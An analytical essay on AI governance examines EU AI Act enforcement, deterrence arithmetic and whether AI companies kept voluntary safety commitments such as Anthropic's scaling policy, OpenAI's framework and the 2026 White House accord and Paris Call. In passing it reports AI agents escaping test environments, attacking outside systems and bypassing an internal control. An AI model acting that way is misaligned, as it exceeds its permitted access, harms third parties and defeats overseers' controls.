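Developers reasonably fear that whoever holds their secrets will leak them. In 2016, hackers broke into the system through which American companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders traded on the stolen information before it became public. Evaluators are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that it had exposed by accident. METR believes that they got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as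 near misses. Each additional inspector who holds a copy of a company's training methods is another target for thieves, which strengthens the company's case for redaction.

Even a regulator with close access to a company must be willing to act on what it sees and carry out its threats. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix those problems.

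If inspectors detect a lie with probability p and the regulator then imposes a fine F with probability s, a developer's expected fine for lying is psF. With p at 0.25 and a fine of $900 million, a regulator that always acts deters any lie worth less than $225 million to the developer. If the regulator acts only one time in five, that threshold falls to $45 million. Raising the fine may not help, because the regulator may be less willing to impose a larger one.

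### Europe's first use of its powers

The European Union (EU) has the strongest legal powers of this kind. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act also allows the Commission to demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

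The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €30 billion up to €900 million, while California can seek $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also demand access to a model, an authority METR lacks, so a provider can't avoid an evaluation by withdrawing its invitation. But the Commission has fewer people than METR who work alongside a developer's staff and hear about problems before anyone writes them down.

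The Commission's first moves concerned the agents that had escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked other organizations' systems. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

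The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover the escapes. If they are right, the Commission's powers largely begin at release, while the incidents that alarmed Amodei happened during testing. A court could take years to decide this, and a company that expects to win has less reason to cooperate in the meantime.

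The Commission may also be unwilling to impose penalties. Restricting a leading model would hurt the European businesses that use it, so developers may doubt that the Commission would do it. Fines on American technology companies also have diplomatic consequences. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its position in online advertising, President Trump threatened trade measures in response. But the Commission did impose that fine, which is better evidence of its resolve than its announcements are.

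OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents themselves. If disclosure mainly brings investigations, the next company may keep quiet. Suppose that reporting an incident leads to an average penalty of D, and the Commission discovers one in four concealed incidents. The penalty for concealment, when discovered, must then be at least 4D, or a company does better by hiding the incident. Since the act sets the same ceiling for both offenses, the Commission can preserve this difference only by keeping fines for promptly disclosed incidents below a quarter of the maximum, or €225 million for the company with a turnover of €30 billion. It would also have to announce this policy in advance, because leniency can't persuade companies to come forward unless they expect it.

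## Have AI companies kept the safety commitments they announced?

Most AI safety commitments are not law, so regulators such as the European Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking them. The value of these commitments depends on whether companies keep them anyway, and the earliest are now old enough to check.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator.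 They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with 4. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with about 45 percent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's business practices better. If so, the scores partly measure what companies would have done without making any commitments.

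Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score | Could outsiders see whether a company kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% | Yes, because the promise is to publish |
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% | Mostly, by examining the output |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Yes, because the offer has to be public |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | No |
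| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Only the governments |

(The labelling score is flattering, because companies that make no sound or images got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent.)

These scores can't show whether companies are more likely to keep the promises that outsiders can check, because a company that kept an uncheckable promise without saying so got no credit. A score of 17 percent could mean that 17 percent of companies protected their weights and all of them said so, or that 85 percent did and only a fifth of those said so. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about their defenses, since a description might help a thief. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for security, so companies can evidently disclose something.

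A point also doesn't prove that a company kept its word, because the researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves. They also gave credit for steps toward a commitment even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta's work with two child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

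The rewards for reporting flaws are more revealing, because a company has to advertise such a reward for it to work. Secrecy therefore can't explain why eight of the 16 companies scored zero. Some companies apparently failed to keep a promise that outsiders could easily check. Every company did report its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Visibility doesn't seem to be enough to make companies keep a promise unless somebody also rewards them for keeping it or penalizes them for breaking it.

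### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to say what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each also promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would keep these promises.

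The deadline made part of the promise easy to check. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found 12 companies with published frameworks. By that count, eight of the 20 signatories had missed a public deadline by most of a year, though several of them were barely building frontier models.

Stelling and colleagues graded the contents of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from only 8 to 35 percent. Even a company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies hadn't quantified the risk they would accept or specified how capable a model would have to become before they paused development. The grades cover only the written frameworks, so a company could score well and then ignore its own.

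xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft and said that it would publish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, noticed in May 2025 that the revised version hadn't appeared. xAI published it in August. Outsiders could detect this breach with a calendar, but they had no way to penalize it except by embarrassing the company.

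### Anthropic rewrites its pause

Companies can also change a promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it lengthened the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. It also disclosed that it had once finished a set of tests three days late, a trivial lapse that nobody outside the company could have discovered.

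Other changes were harder to find. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic Is Quietly Backpedalling on Its Safety Commitments*, reported that Anthropic had originally promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before training a model that needed the third. Later versions of its safety policy left this out. Anthropic's summary of its revisions didn't highlight the change, although a marked-up copy of the policy showed it. In May 2025 the company also narrowed its third-level security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard.

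The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in advance. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead (Perrigo, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). Anthropic also argued that no single company could achieve some of the higher safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to regular risk reports, including the ones METR later criticized.

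Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A harsher reading is that Anthropic kept the promise only until it might have begun to hurt the company.

The stag hunt helps explain the change. A developer that stops alone does worse than one that races too, so even a sincere promise to stop regardless of what rivals do is not credible. Stopping alone would make sense only if training an unsafe model were worse than falling behind. Kaplan's explanation suggests that Anthropic had decided it was not, at least while others were willing to train such models anyway.

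Nine months later, the company delayed a training run, although no outsider could have made it do so. It was evidently still willing to pause after dropping its promise. But rivals could no longer plan on a pause, and the promise had been useful mainly because it let them do that.

### OpenAI's allowance for rivals

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. The revision removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for users and its investigations of influence campaigns.

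The revision also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the danger. Critics thought the provision would encourage developers to compete by lowering their safety standards.

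A clause like this is more credible than a promise to be careful regardless, because it requires the company to do only what it will probably still want to do. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are good enough, and it could make an honest mistake. Suppose a rival releases six models in a year, and each has a 10 percent chance of looking unsafe when it isn't. There is then a 47 percent chance that at least one appears to justify lower standards. If OpenAI lowers its standards in response, a rival with a similar clause may do the same. Companies with such clauses would therefore benefit from inspecting one another's safeguards.

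Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out a change missing from the company's list of changes. The new framework had a narrower requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. As with Anthropic's fourth level, anyone could find the change by comparing the two documents, but few people would have known to look.

### Broken, revised or too vague to break

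A partner that relied on a commitment fares better if the other side withdraws openly than if it cheats. In the two-developer game, B gets 0 if A breaks the limit in secret. If A announces in time that it is leaving, B can race too and each gets 3, so A loses the payoff of 10 that made cheating attractive. An agreement can therefore let parties leave if they give the others enough notice to react. Eight days is not much notice, and SB 53 doesn't require advance notice at all.

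Some broken commitments become public only when people with inside knowledge disclose them. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cited people familiar with the team who said it never received close to that amount. OpenAI had given itself four years, so it could have argued that it still had time, but it had already disbanded the team when the article appeared.

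When a promise is vague, nobody can establish whether the company kept it. The 2023 signatories promised reports on all "significant" new public releases. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Each company interpreted its promise as not yet requiring anything, and OpenAI did so again when it answered the Midas Project in 2026.

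Partners learn much more about a company from a breach of its commitments than from a dispute over their wording, because a careful company and a careless one can both defend a convenient interpretation.

### The White House accord, clause by clause

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the new official American term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, along with regular meetings to set standards.

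| What the accord asks for | Who could detect a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models and keep them from hacking other systems | Staff, or a victim after an attack | Repairs, if the board insists |
| An internal team that checks those controls | Staff and directors | A report to the board committee |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Anyone, if there is none; only insiders, if the audit is poor | A report to the board committee |
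| An independent board committee that makes sure problems are fixed | Outsiders can see whether it exists, but not whether it acts | Embarrassment |
| Regular meetings between the companies | The other companies | Embarrassment |

The clause on internal controls could require companies either to make an effort or to achieve a result. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the leading companies already had such controls, and that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack had bypassed one of them. If the clause requires only an effort, OpenAI could have complied fully and its model could still have carried out that attack. If it requires that models never hack anyone, the next such attack will be a breach, and the victim will know about it.

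The internal team and the board committee could do more good than it sounds. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the New York Times revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. Under the accord, people who find a problem report to directors as well as to the executives who want to release the product. Directors also have a reason to act on a warning, because shareholders of a company incorporated in Delaware, as many American companies are, can sue directors who knowingly ignore signs of serious trouble, although the shareholders seldom win.

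Only the outside audit involves someone the company doesn't employ, but the auditor reports to the board, not the public. A bad audit would therefore be hard to detect, for the same reasons that pollution audits in Gujarat went wrong for years.

The government is unlikely to punish a breach. The accord imposes no penalty, and President Trump called it morally binding and told companies to police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. It also reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with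 Trump. The donation doesn't show that anybody bought leniency, but it makes a threat to punish OpenAI less convincing.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. The accord predates this group and gives it no authority over the signatories. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, but it has no equivalent of the courts that usually enforce one.

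The accord's text is at least public. In August, AI companies had accepted another voluntary arrangement that lets the government review frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration didn't plan to publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. They also couldn't tell whether a company had kept the agreement, and a company that did would get no public credit.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

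Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are on both lists. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

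| What signatories promise | Who could detect a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format | Anyone, if nothing appears; only the publisher knows what it left out | Embarrassment |
| Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize | The authorities, where standards exist | Whatever national law provides |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Staff, and outsiders who test the models | A legal penalty where the law already requires disclosure |
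| Support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Hardly anyone, since the developer can dispute what is appropriate | Nothing |
| Be able to shut down models within their control, including during training | Staff, or an inspector who asks for a demonstration | Nothing |
| Improve the sharing of serious incidents | Staff and victims | Nothing |
| Offer whistleblowers confidential channels (governments only) | Any employee who looks for one | Political pressure |

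The second qualification in the clause on independent evaluation is that support should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never admitted outside evaluators could argue that excluding them is its existing practice. The incident clause requires even less, because signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. A company could meet that commitment just by considering the subject.

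The shutdown clause is much better. It covers training and internal use, where the most serious incidents of 2026 happened, and an evaluator inside the company could ask for a drill to check whether the shutdown mechanism works. The words "within their control" exclude copies of a model that other people have downloaded, which matters for signatories that publish their weights. In the declaration, signatories acknowledge the danger that users will strip the safeguards from such copies, but they don't commit to addressing it.

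The promise to comply with national standards adds little, although it sounds the strictest. Companies already have to follow binding rules where they exist, and elsewhere there may be nothing to comply with. The governments' promise to protect whistleblowers could matter more, because staff would be among the first to know about a breach of most of these clauses.

None of these promises has a deadline, so a signatory of the Paris Call can always say that it is still working on them. The Seoul signatories, by contrast, were visibly late if they had published nothing by the end of the Paris summit. Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The declaration also contains no shared limits on risk. The Dutch version adds "verification" to the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but it doesn't set up a body to do it.

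### In defense of voluntary pledges

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that companies should announce good practices as well as adopt them, because an announcement makes a company more likely to follow through, earns it credit and encourages rivals to do the same. If a measure would be expensive and ineffective for one company alone, AI Lab Watch recommends a conditional promise. The company would say it will act once it has assurance that every other frontier developer will too, and explain what would count as assurance. Anthropic partly follows this advice by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, but a recommendation doesn't oblige Anthropic to act when the others do.

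A public promise can also create common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. On September 12, 2026, leaders of the four largest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They didn't define "slow", so none of them could break the promise. But a developer in a stag hunt races partly because it assumes that its rivals would never consider stopping, and the endorsements made that assumption harder to defend. They also gave critics grounds to press the labs. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise treat their statements as a bid for regulatory capture.

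Pledges can lead to law. Anthropic's voluntary 2023 framework came before the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, and in 2025 both the European Union's code of practice and SB 53 built on the same idea. Mowshowitz reports in *The Week in AI Governance* that every important AI company except Meta had backed the European code's safety chapter, which strengthened their commitments and made them enforceable. Pledges can also outlast law. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments companies had made to Biden's White House.

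These commitments can also take the place of law, because a government that wants to avoid regulating can point to a signed accord as proof that it has acted. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The accord allows for future legislation, and Amodei called it only "a start", but Sacks treated it as a finished achievement, according to Basu.

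The record better supports another defense, that a written promise gives employees and journalists a standard to cite. Former staff, reporters and watchdog groups compared what companies had done with what they had written, and so exposed the missing computing power, the missing xAI framework and the quieter revisions by Anthropic and OpenAI. An employee who can name the clause a company is breaking is also harder to dismiss than one who can only say they feel uneasy.

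Journalists can embarrass a company that breaks its safety commitments, but they can't make it halt a dangerous model. In *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism*, Freese (2026) thinks these promises are better than none, but points out that the same company often sets the danger threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it, bears the cost of stopping and decides what happens next.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, on what they did to fulfill it and whether they changed anything as a result. For the White House accord, the report would be due at the end of March 2027. Each company could name its outside auditor and the members of its board committee, and give the dates on which the committee received reports. This would reveal no trade secrets and would let outsiders check whether the audits and board oversight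 exist, though not whether they are effective.
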